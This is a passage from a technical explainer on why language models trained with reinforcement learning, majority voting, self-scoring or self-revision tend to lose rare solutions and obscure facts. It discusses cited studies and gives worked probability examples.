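The benefit depends on rewriting the original document each time. Suppose each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping a minor detail. If a model rewrites the original ten times, the chance that every version omits the detail is one in ten billion, assuming the omissions are independent. If it instead rewrites the original once, then rewrites that version, and so on, the detail has only a 35% chance of surviving to the tenth version. Both procedures produce ten synthetic documents, so the amount of synthetic data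 doesn't show which one was used.

Outside information also has to include the rare case. Ten thousand new web pages will not help preserve what a model knows about a village if none of them mentions it, but a single page from the village's archive can supply hundreds of exercises. If that page gives the wrong founding date, the exercises will repeat it, and the model will learn it as thoroughly as it would have learned the right one.

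## Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts

A model can learn from its own attempts as well as from documents if a computer can check its answers. It tries a problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), mainly for mathematics and programming. A verifier compares each answer with a known result or runs the model's code on test cases. The verifier is separate from the model, whereas some other methods reward a model according to its own verdicts.

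In this setting, a "rare" solution is a correct one that the model seldom produces. The problem may be common and well documented, like a textbook exercise that the model gets right once in 100 tries. The method does not help with a fact that nobody has recorded, because no verifier can check the answer.

### Rewarding answers that beat the group average

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from 2024, or a variant of it. One step of training works like this:

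1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

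$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group average}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so training strongly reinforces a rare success when it occurs. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the model.

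### Better with one try, worse with many

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that this training raises the chance of solving a problem in one try (pass@1) but can lower the chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries (pass@*k*) when *k* is large. According to Yang's summary in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the base model overtakes the trained one once *k* reaches the hundreds. On two maths tests, with up to 1,024 tries per problem, 0–1% of the problems were solved by the trained model but not the base model.

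To see how both can happen, let *p* be the chance that one answer to a problem is correct. With *k* independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

and pass@*k* is the average of this over all the problems in a test. Suppose a test has two problems, and training raises *p* from 30% to 90% on one but lowers it from 1% to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%. Pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

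The higher pass@1 helps a user who asks a chatbot a question once, while pass@256 matters when a user can generate many answers and check them, for instance by running each candidate program.

It is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Every answer in AIME, an American maths competition that many of these studies use as a test, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve 23% of the problems at pass@256. A base model whose wrong answers vary widely is more likely to guess correctly than a trained model that keeps repeating one wrong answer, so some of the base model's lead on such tests may be luck.

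### How a group misses a rare solution

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.99⁸, or 92.3%. The chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Someone who checks 256 answers will therefore usually find a correct one, but a training algorithm that samples eight will usually get only failures. Even if training returns to the problem ten times, and the probability stays at 1%, there is a 45% chance that all 80 attempts fail.

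Eight failed attempts at a problem do not change the model, so they do no direct harm. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the damage comes from updates on other problems, which alter the same parameters. Those updates can make a rare solution even less likely before it has turned up often enough to be reinforced. In standard theory, an algorithm that could average over every answer the model might give would strengthen any correct solution, however rare. The loss comes from small samples, which is also why a model trained on its own text loses rare words.

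A group can also miss a rare solution to a problem that the model often solves in some other way. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the model without containing the rare solution. Let μ be the chance that an answer is correct by any method, τ the chance that it is correct by the rare method, and *N* the size of the group. The chance that no answer uses the rare method is (1 − τ)^*N*. Some of those groups have no effect because all their answers are correct by other methods, which has probability (μ − τ)^*N*, or because all are wrong, which has probability (1 − μ)^*N*. Subtracting both gives

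$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

If the model gets a problem right half the time (μ = 0.5) and uses a rare method in 2% of its answers (τ = 0.02), the probability that a group changes the model but misses the rare method is 0.48 for groups of two, 0.84 for groups of eight and 0.08 for groups of 128. In half of the groups of two, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the model doesn't change. A group of 128 usually includes the rare method. A group of eight nearly always changes the model and usually misses the rare method.

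A missed method becomes less likely because probabilities must add up to 100%. In a simplified version of the example, the common method starts at 48%, the rare one at 2% and wrong answers at 50%. Each update doubles the weight of the common method, halves that of wrong answers, leaves that of the rare method unchanged, and then rescales all three so they total 100%. After three updates, the model is right 98% of the time, but the rare method has fallen from 2% to 0.5%.

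Plyusov and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but with medium-sized groups it became concentrated on a small fraction of the correct answers.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on maths problems using five group sizes. The "other tasks" are science questions, logic puzzles and instruction-following tasks. The second column gives the formula's results for the example above, and the remaining columns give the percentage of problems solved.

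| Answers per group | Chance of missing the rare method (example) | Maths, pass@1 | Maths, pass@256 | Other tasks, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 10.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 59.7 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 61.7 |

Pass@256 in maths is lowest where the formula gives the highest chance of a miss. The match is partly luck, since real problems have many different values of μ and τ. Groups of four also did better than the example suggests. Groups of two scored only about one point lower than groups of eight on pass@1, and 11 points higher on pass@256.

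The reversal also does not always occur. With groups of two, the trained model did better than the base model on maths at both one try and 256 tries. CISPO, a variant of GRPO, did the same with groups of eight, reaching 73.2% at 256 tries. But on the other tasks, every version fell below the base model at 256 tries.

### Why losing a method can mean losing a problem

Losing a rare method does no harm on problems the model can solve another way, but it matters if that method is the only way to solve a different problem.

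Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, describes a model as a mixture of strategies that it applies to all problems. Training shifts the mixture towards strategies with a higher average success rate *f*:

$$\text{new share} \;\propto\; \text{old share} \times e^{t f}$$

where *t* measures how long the training lasts. Suppose strategy A always solves 80 of 100 problems and strategy B always solves the other 20, and neither can solve the other's problems. The model starts by using A 90% of the time. With *t* = 4, the shares change as follows:

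| | Share of A | Share of B | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 10% | 74% | 93% |
| After training | 99% | 1% | 79% | 82% |

Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of solving at least one problem. If the hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies with below-average success, the base model's pass@*k* must overtake the trained model's at some value of *k*.

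According to the paper's subtitle, every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@*k*, but the theorem is weaker than that. Liu gives a counterexample with three problems and three strategies, each of which is the best for one problem. One strategy solves all three problems at least 96% of the time, and switching to it entirely does not lower success on any of them. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't settle researchers' disagreement about whether training creates new ones.

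Experimental evidence supports the idea that training on some problems harms performance on others. Plyusov and colleagues trained models to navigate mazes and counted only one path through each maze as correct, so there were no alternative solutions to lose. Pass@*k* still dropped early in training. By the end, the models trained with GRPO solved 66–76% of mazes in one attempt, depending on group size, and only 67–77% in 256 attempts, so the extra attempts barely helped.

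### Which problems disappear

Zhou sorted 3,000 maths problems by how often the base model solved them. The important group, called boundary problems, are those the model solves in about 0.2% to 10% of tries. It will probably fail such a problem on a single try but has a fair chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

After GRPO training with groups of eight, pass@256 on boundary problems fell by 39 points. The drop barely shows on a test that mixes easy and hard problems. On Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, pass@1 averaged over three training runs rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while average pass@256 fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%. On MATH500, an easier test, both rose.

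Zhou's counts are inconsistent. One table reports that an average of 654 boundary problems went from solved to unsolved, while another gives 201 for all problems. The count for boundary problems can't exceed the count for all problems, so either the tables cover different sets of problems or one of the figures is wrong. It is plausible that the losses fall mainly on boundary problems, since this follows from the arithmetic of small groups, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

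### Does training add new solutions?

Yue and colleagues' result suggests that reinforcement learning makes a model more consistent at what it could already do. Yang tested this on 20 publicly released models, comparing each with the model its developers had started from. All the starting models already used thinking, a case that Yue and colleagues had left open. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

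- Finishing is giving an answer before the model reaches its limit on the number of tokens.
- Reliability is being right more often once the model has finished.
- Reach is solving problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same count in the other direction.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. Much of this gain disappears when the base model is given more tokens. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%, but the base models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. For the 16 models whose base model already had enough tokens at the limit used in training, the gain was mostly in reliability and averaged about three points in physics.

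Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and maths problems. The subtraction is needed because eight failures don't show that a model lacks a solution. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt fails eight times in a row 92% of the time.

Yang therefore examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. In 121 of them, the base models got many more tries:

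- In 87 cases, the base model solved the problem within another 56 tries.
- In 22, the difference between the models disappeared when both answered again.
- In nine, the base model had the right answer in a form that the checker rejected.
- Three were real.

Reading the other 23 cases turned up two more. That leaves five of 144, or 3.5%.

The definition of reach leaves out some gains that might be new. If the base model never solves a problem and fails to finish even one of its eight answers, Yang counts the trained model's success as finishing or reliability. Such problems account for between a tenth and a third of the gain, and the base models solved fewer than half of them even with 64,000 tokens. Counting these successes as new would raise reach to 6.7 points for one model, ProRL v2. But Yang found that in 56 of 57 such problems where one step was decisive, the base model had written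 that step somewhere in its attempts. Language models did most of the reading of those attempts, and nobody checked the result by hand.

ProRL v2 belongs to the main opposing line of work, in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. If rare solutions appear only after many attempts, longer training should find more of them. ProRL v2 was trained for 3,000 steps and accounts for two of Yang's five real cases. But among the 16 models with a published number of steps, those trained for longer had hardly any more reach.

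The strongest evidence for new solutions comes from a different kind of task, writing formal specifications. A formal specification states precisely what counts as a correct output. For sorting, it would require the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn a description of a programming problem into a specification in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Here the base model is one they had already trained on 19,492 examples of specifications and programs.

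Reinforcement learning raised the larger model's pass@1 from 18.7% to 65.7%. With 256 tries per problem, the base model solved 85.7% of the 300 test problems, still fewer than the 88.2% the trained model solved with eight. With 256 tries, the trained model solved 96.3%. It solved 33 problems that the base model did not, and missed one that the base model solved.

Two features of this experiment may explain its different result. First, the reward gave partial credit, such as 0.1 for a specification that did not compile and 0.2 for one that compiled but failed its tests. In 37% of the larger model's groups for this task, no answer was fully correct. The algorithm would have learned nothing from these groups with right-or-wrong marking, but partial credit separated better answers from worse ones in 88% of them, so a model could improve on a problem before solving it. Second, a specification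 is much harder to guess than a number from 0 to 999, so the base model gained less from luck.

The comparison has weaknesses too. The earlier training on examples had cut the model's score on a maths competition from 84.1% to 31.0%, so the base model may already have lost some of the original model's abilities. The verifier relied partly on other language models' judgements, and experts who reviewed 100 accepted specifications found ten wrong. Such mistakes may be more common among problems where the verifier accepted only one of 256 attempts.

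The dispute is partly about what "new" means. By the 3/*n* rule used for driverless cars, 256 failures without a success show only that the chance of success is below about 1.2% per try, with 95% confidence. In principle, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so no finite number of failures can prove that a solution was absent. Raising a solution's probability from one in a million to one in two might count as reweighting in theory, but anyone using the model would call it a new ability. Yang's results show that such large changes were uncommon in the physics and maths models. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that they can happen when the reward guides a model towards a solution it almost never reaches.

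Most of these models are small. Plyusov and colleagues used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, Zhou used one with 7 billion, and Wang and colleagues used models with 9 and 27 billion. Of Yang's 20 models, 18 have at most 7 billion and the largest has 32 billion. DeepSeek-V3, by comparison, has 671 billion. Four of Yang's five models with at least 7 billion parameters had higher reach in physics than any smaller model. This might mean that reach grows with size, but the answer checker was stricter with larger models, and a more lenient checker reduced the largest model's reach from 1.3 points to 0.4.

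### Giving easy problems less weight

Larger groups miss fewer rare solutions, but the cost of generating answers grows in proportion. Plyusov and colleagues instead kept groups of eight and reduced the influence of problems that the model already solves often. Their method, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by

$$(1 - \text{share of the group's answers that are correct})^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.94 when one of eight answers is correct and 0.35 when seven are. Updates from easy problems therefore do less to reinforce the methods the model already uses most.

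These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, along with some alternatives that the researchers tried. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256.

| Training | Maths | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9 / 70.5 | 9.3 / 70.7 |
| GRPO | 37.3 / 64.1 | 17.1 / 55.9 |
| GRPO with smaller updates throughout | 37.8 / 69.2 | 16.4 / 57.9 |
| GRPO with a penalty for leaving the base model | 37.2 / 72.0 | 19.4 / 60.0 |
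| F-GRPO | 38.6 / 70.3 | 19.2 / 63.3 |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7 / 73.8 | 17.9 / 68.3 |

F-GRPO raised pass@256 in maths from 64.1% to 70.3%, close to the base model's score, and kept the gain in pass@1. It restored lost solutions but did not extend the range of problems the model could solve. On the other tasks, it recovered only half the loss.

In maths, making every update smaller, by about as much as F-GRPO does on average, recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points gained, so most of the benefit does not depend on which problems get less weight. On the other tasks it recovered only 2 of 7.4 points, so the choice of problems seems to matter more there. Differential smoothing, an existing method, kept more solutions than F-GRPO but had a slightly lower pass@1.

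Plyusov and colleagues added the weighting to three training methods on three models, and pass@256 in maths rose in all nine combinations, by 0.3 to 8.1 points.

### Anchoring hard problems to the base model

Zhou's remedy treats problems differently according to how well the base model does on them. Before training on a problem, the base model answers it eight times. If at least one answer is correct, GRPO proceeds as usual. If none is, the algorithm ignores the rewards for that problem and applies a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the average, over the tokens the model writes, of

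$$\log(\text{probability under the current model}) - \log(\text{probability under the base model})$$

On Omni-MATH, this raised pass@1 from 25.1% with ordinary GRPO to 29.0%, and pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%. The anchored model also did better than the base model at every number of tries tested. Liu's theorem could still hold if the base model overtakes the anchored model beyond 256 tries, or if some strategies are good enough to replace others.

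About 70% of the problems failed the initial test, so the model improved while receiving rewards on only a minority of its training set. In single runs, removing those problems from training gave scores of 26.7% and 70.5%, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from not training on them. Anchoring the same share of problems at random gave a pass@1 of 22.4%, which was worse than ordinary GRPO.

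Eight tries are a crude test, because a problem with a 1% success rate passes only 7.7% of the time and otherwise stays anchored. Anchoring helps keep the solution's probability from falling to zero, but the algorithm then gives no reward when the model does find the solution. Zhou accepts that anchoring can only preserve what the base model has. Anchoring also has to start early, because the penalty applies to text that the current model writes and can't bring back a solution that has stopped appearing.

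### Rewarding the group for one success

Another approach is to train for pass@*k* directly, by rewarding a set of *k* answers if any one of them is correct. Yang cites several methods of this kind. Their appeal is clear from how much pass@*k* rises when the chance of success *p* on one problem rises slightly:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For *k* = 1 this is always 1, so a small improvement is worth the same on any problem. For *k* = 8 it is about 7.5 when *p* is 1% and 0.06 when *p* is 50%, so the same improvement is worth about 120 times as much on the harder problem. F-GRPO also gives harder problems more weight, but the difference is much smaller. The drawback is that training does little to improve reliability on problems the model already solves half the time, which is what someone who asks only once would want.

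Rewarding pass@*k* does not help if every answer in the group is wrong, because there is no correct answer to reinforce. Developers can try to produce a first correct answer by giving the model hints during training. QuestA includes part of a reference solution in every training prompt, and KnowRL adds relevant pieces of knowledge to about four prompts in five. On Yang's harder set of physics problems, these two had the highest reach of the 20 models, but at most 1.8 points. KnowRL also trains on QuestA's problems, so the choice of problems may explain their lead better than the hints do.

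In a small experiment, Yang also trained a model with eight billion parameters repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems. The model's success rate on those problems rose from 10% to 28%, but it did no better on 293 other hard problems.

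## A model as judge of its own answers

Training on verified rewards works only when a computer can mark the answer. No program can mark a translation into Quechua, an unconfirmed diagnosis or a claim about an obscure engineer. Developers who want a model to improve on such questions without paying experts can use the model's own judgement instead. There are three common ways to do this:

- In a majority vote, the model answers the same question many times, and the most frequent answer counts as correct.
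- In self-scoring, the model rates each of its answers, and the developers keep those with high ratings.
- In critique and revision, the model writes down what is wrong with its answer and then answers again.

Any of these can improve a single reply or supply training data. They can correct a model's neglect of rare cases only if the model is better at judging answers about those cases than at producing them.

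### When more votes help

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and makes one common mistake 50% of the time. The other 20% of its answers are scattered over many different mistakes. The table shows how often the right answer wins the vote, and how often it would win if the 30% and 50% were swapped. Ties are split evenly.

| Answers in the vote | Right answer 30%, common mistake 50% | Right answer 50%, common mistake 30% |
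|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 16 | 18% | 82% |
| 64 | 3% | 97% |
| 256 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

More votes therefore help on the second question and make the mistake almost certain on the first.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for questions with only two possible answers. If the model is right with probability ρ and answers *m* times, where *m* is odd, the chance that the vote goes against its more probable answer is at most

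$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

With ρ at 0.4, the vote is wrong at least 87% of the time with 101 votes and more than 99.7% of the time with 301. Extra votes reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct the result on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong. Without outside information, the model generally can't identify these questions, because a confident mistake looks the same as a confident right answer.

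### Training on the winning answer

*TTRL* (2025) describes test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the solutions. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most frequent one becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of the 64 answers and rewards those that match the label.

This can raise scores a great deal. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tried it on four maths tests. Average accuracy rose from 17.3% to 24.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 36.3% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.3% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B.

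Scores can rise without any new information because a model that gives the right answer 60% of the time learns to give it almost every time. The same process does harm when the model makes the same mistake 50% of the time and gives the right answer 30% of the time. If each update doubles the weight of the most common answer relative to the others, three updates raise the mistake to 89% and cut the right answer to 7%. A verifier would have rewarded the right answer.

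Lin and colleagues followed individual problems through training on two of the tests. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and continued to do so. They learned to solve only 0.7% and got worse at 21.6%. Among the problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong on MATH-500, the right answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none in the final third, and it rarely recovered.

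Lin and colleagues suggest that this collapse happens because training on hard problems damages the model's performance on easier ones. Zhou explained losses under verified rewards the same way. The effect of a single vote doesn't explain the collapse, since training should strengthen the winning answer.

Their count of damaged problems may be too high. They report that Llama-3.2-3B got worse at 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, and that the right answer made up only 3.3% of its responses once the votes had settled. If that 3.3% applied to all the damaged problems, the model could score at most about 48% on the test, but it scored 52.1%.

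Their remedy measures how often the most common answer to a problem changes from one training step to the next, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. While the most common answer keeps changing, training gives smaller rewards for matching it and also slightly rewards any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If the votes later settle on one answer, the algorithm often skips the problem. For Qwen2.5-7B, this method raised the average score from 42.3% to 45.5%. But an answer with a 10% probability would almost never get a quarter of 64 votes, so the method does little to protect answers that are already rare.

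### Does the right answer to a rare question usually lose?

Some indirect evidence suggests that it does. Lin and colleagues found that right answers disappeared sooner on harder tests and less often in stronger models. Kandpal and colleagues' results on obscure facts are consistent with this. But hard maths problems are not rare facts, and neither Lin's team nor Wang's sorted questions by how often the subject appears in training data.

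Voting can also work very well on rare facts when the model gives the right answer only occasionally, provided its mistakes are scattered. Suppose a model gives an obscure person's correct birthday 10% of the time and spreads the other 90% evenly over 300 wrong dates. In a vote among 64 sampled answers, the right date gets about six votes on average and each wrong date about 0.2, so the right date wins about 95% of the time.

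A model is most at risk of confirming its own error when a rare case resembles a common one. It may mistake the rare case for the common one, as when ChatGPT took Marwala's grandmother for his wife. If it does so in most of its attempts, a majority vote across those attempts will select the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues report results that fit this account. They tested majority-vote training on AIME 2024 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. The table gives percent accuracy before and after training.

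| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.9 → 3.3 | 24.1 → 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.9 → 16.7 | 29.6 → 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2 → 20.0 | 34.3 → 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.1 → 19.1 | 25.8 → 28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.4 → 13.3 | 26.4 → 27.9 |

The models started lower on AIME than on GPQA but mostly gained more. One possible reason is that wrong answers can be spread over hundreds of numbers on AIME but only three options on GPQA. The tests also differ in subject, so this comparison can't show whether the number of possible wrong answers explains the difference in gains.

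AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and several of the final scores correspond to a whole number of solved problems. For example, 16.7% is five out of 30 and 20.0% is six. One would expect this if the trained models gave the same answer to a problem on every attempt, and so solved it either every time or never.

Wang and colleagues' method makes more cautious updates when the winning answer has a smaller share of the vote. It matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 comparisons, although training collapsed under every method in two of those 24. It reduces the harm from close votes, but the researchers say it can't correct a wrong answer with a clear lead.

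*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a vote throws away every answer except the most common one, including any that are correct.

### Voting on meaning

Two good translations of a sentence rarely match word for word, so nobody can count identical answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, count similar ones instead:

1. The model writes 64 responses to the same request.
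2. A small separate program turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The algorithm groups similar responses and keeps only the largest group.
4. Within that group, it finds the response most like the others and the one least like them.
5. Training makes the first of these more likely relative to the second.

They compared this with self-scoring, in which the model rated its own responses on a five-point scale. These are some of the results for the two largest models. The scores measure overlap with a human-written text, so higher is better.

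| Model and task | Before training | Self-scoring | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, French to English | 19.7 | 21.2 | 21.8 |
| Llama-8B, French to English | 24.3 | 11.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen-7B, news summaries | 16.4 | 7.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama-8B, news summaries | 20.7 | 0.1 | 20.7 |

Self-scoring sometimes ruined the model, while semantic voting was much safer and took only 0.1–5% as much computing time to choose training examples. The gains for Llama-8B were tiny. When Jiang and colleagues reversed the preferences, training the model to favour the least typical response, it usually became worse than before training, so the votes do contain information about quality.

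Semantic voting is still a poor way to protect unusual answers. If a word is used in a rare sense and only five of 64 translations render it correctly, the algorithm may discard all five before the vote. It may also treat "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" as nearly the same. The experiments covered translation into English from German, French, Russian and Spanish, which all have plenty of written text, so they don't show how the method performs on languages that have little.

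### Scoring by the same model

Self-scoring helps only if the model gives its right answers higher ratings than its wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *s* the share of right answers that the judge keeps, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it keeps. The accuracy of the answers it keeps is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right. When it judges them, it keeps 30 of the right answers and 20 of the 60 wrong ones. Accuracy is 60% among the kept answers, up from 40% among all of them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation–verification gap as this increase, here 20 points. If the model keeps right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero.

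The same judge is less useful when right answers are scarce. If only 5% of the answers are right, about 11% of those it keeps will be right, so training on them would mostly teach mistakes.

Song and colleagues measured the gap by having models write 128 answers to each question and rate each answer once. On Natural Questions, the gap was below one percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size tested, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. Their explanation is that recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as producing it.

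On small sudoku puzzles, by contrast, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved only 8.8%, but keeping only the solutions it rated as correct raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. A solver can check a finished sudoku by applying the rules, even if it has never seen that puzzle before. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, so a task that is easy to check in theory may still be too hard for a particular model to check.

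Repeating the process soon stops helping. On school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of training, at about the same rate in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few tries, but less likely to solve it within many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to recognise correct answers they rarely gave.

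A stronger model makes a better judge, and Song and colleagues found that the gap grew when larger models judged the same answers. Stronger judges are less promising for obscure facts, because these tend to be rare in every large text collection, and a judge from another company may lack them too.

### Recognising a fact that the model can't produce

More recent work shows that models can sometimes judge facts better than they produce them. In *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), researchers trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. They then asked each model to name the cure and to say whether a given substance was the cure. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability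 to verify them declined more slowly.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using records from 2002 to 2024 of share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, listed here from most to least written about. They found three stages. With too little coverage, models can neither produce a fact nor verify it. With more, they can verify it but often can't produce it, and with enough they can do both. The lottery numbers didn't reach the last stage in any year.

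Basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle stage. GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked whether a given score was right, it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If the model could judge its own answers that well, keeping only those it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

A model probably can't judge its own answers that well. The researchers supplied the wrong scores in this test, and a model's own mistakes are likely to be harder for it to reject. The choice of wrong answer mattered in a test on the weekly American singles chart, where models were asked whether a song held a certain position in a certain week. They were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the position a week earlier or later. The difficulty of rejecting plausible answers may partly explain why Song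 and colleagues found almost no gap for facts, since their judges had to assess the models' own mistakes. Their models were also older and weaker.

Models may also continue to accept outdated facts. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models to replace an old answer with a new one, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct. A model retrained on a correction to an obscure record can therefore give the corrected answer and still accept the old one.

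Self-judgement may therefore help with moderately obscure facts, for which the model has some knowledge that it can't reliably produce. It can't help with facts so rare that the model does no better than guessing when it checks them.

### Drift towards easy problems

A perfect judge would not prevent neglect either, because it can only choose among the answers the model writes. Suppose a model gets an easy problem right 90% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. If it tries each problem eight times and trains on its correct solutions, it will have on average 7.2 solutions to the easy problem and 0.4 to the hard one, with a 66% chance of having none for the hard one. The next round of training starts from a model that has practised mostly on easy problems.

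Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, observed this drift in four models. They checked answers against known solutions, so misjudged answers did not cause it. The training data the models wrote for themselves had fewer difficult problems than the original data, and its solutions were shorter and its text more predictable. After four rounds of this training, Mistral-7B's accuracy on three maths tests was 25.2%, compared with 28.3% after training once on the original solutions.

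With eight tries per problem, Llama2-7B found a correct solution to 52.6% of the problems. Allowing up to 128 tries on the hard ones raised this to 80.7%, but the model had to write seven times as many solutions.

Ding and colleagues got better results by giving the model hints, which could be the final answer, the full solution, the first few steps, or comments from a stronger model. The first few steps gave the best accuracy on the three tests, 25.9% compared with 21.5% for ordinary self-training, and required only about 60% more attempts. With the full solution, the model produced correct answers to 99.9% of the problems, but its test accuracy was lower, at 24.3%. Models shown the full solution tended to skip steps, which may have made their own solutions less useful for training.

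All these hints depended on known solutions, so they are impossible for a case that nobody has worked out.

### Critique and revision

A critique can find a mistake that a vote would repeat. For example, a model that has named a rare disease might notice on rereading that the disease affects only children, and that the patient is 60. But the model might also talk itself out of a correct answer. If *a* is its accuracy before revision, *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils, its accuracy afterwards is

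$$a(1-b) + (1-a)c$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 common cases right. If revision corrects six of the 20 mistakes but changes four right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises to 82%. On 100 rare cases, the model might start with 30 right, then correct four of the 70 mistakes and lose six right answers, perhaps by replacing an unfamiliar diagnosis with a familiar one, so accuracy would fall to 28%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a revision method can improve a model's average accuracy while making it worse on rare cases.

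Ding and colleagues found that a model can correct many of its mistakes when it receives good criticism. When Llama2-7B got a problem wrong, a larger model, Llama3-70B, analysed the mistake, and the smaller model tried again. The smaller model eventually solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 52.6% under ordinary self-training. However, the larger model had the correct solution, and the experiment doesn't show that a model can write such criticism itself.

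Models may need outside evidence to revise their answers successfully on rare cases. DeepSeek-V3 diagnosed rare diseases far better as part of DeepRare, a system that looks up each disease it proposes, than it did alone. But DeepRare has other tools, so this comparison doesn't show how much the lookups contributed. A better test would give one model the same number of revisions with and without documents and compare the results on rare cases.

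### Knowing when knowledge is thin

A model can detect that it is guessing even when it lacks the right answer. The simplest sign is disagreement between its answers to the same question, and Kalai and colleagues base their two-answer check on this.

Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. On the question where the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same common mistake 50% of the time, two attempts agree about 34% of the time, and roughly three-quarters of those agreements are on the mistake. Comparing attempts catches scattered guesses but misses cases where the model consistently substitutes something common for something rare.

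A model's own probabilities are also an unreliable guide. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how language models rank possible next words. They made a model continue from many different words, including unlikely ones, and had another model judge whether the results made sense. Acceptable words were mixed with unacceptable ones far down the ranking, so no cut-off separated them well. Larger models were only slightly better. The study tested whether text made sense, not whether it was true, but it suggests that a low probability doesn't distinguish an unusual right answer from a wrong one.

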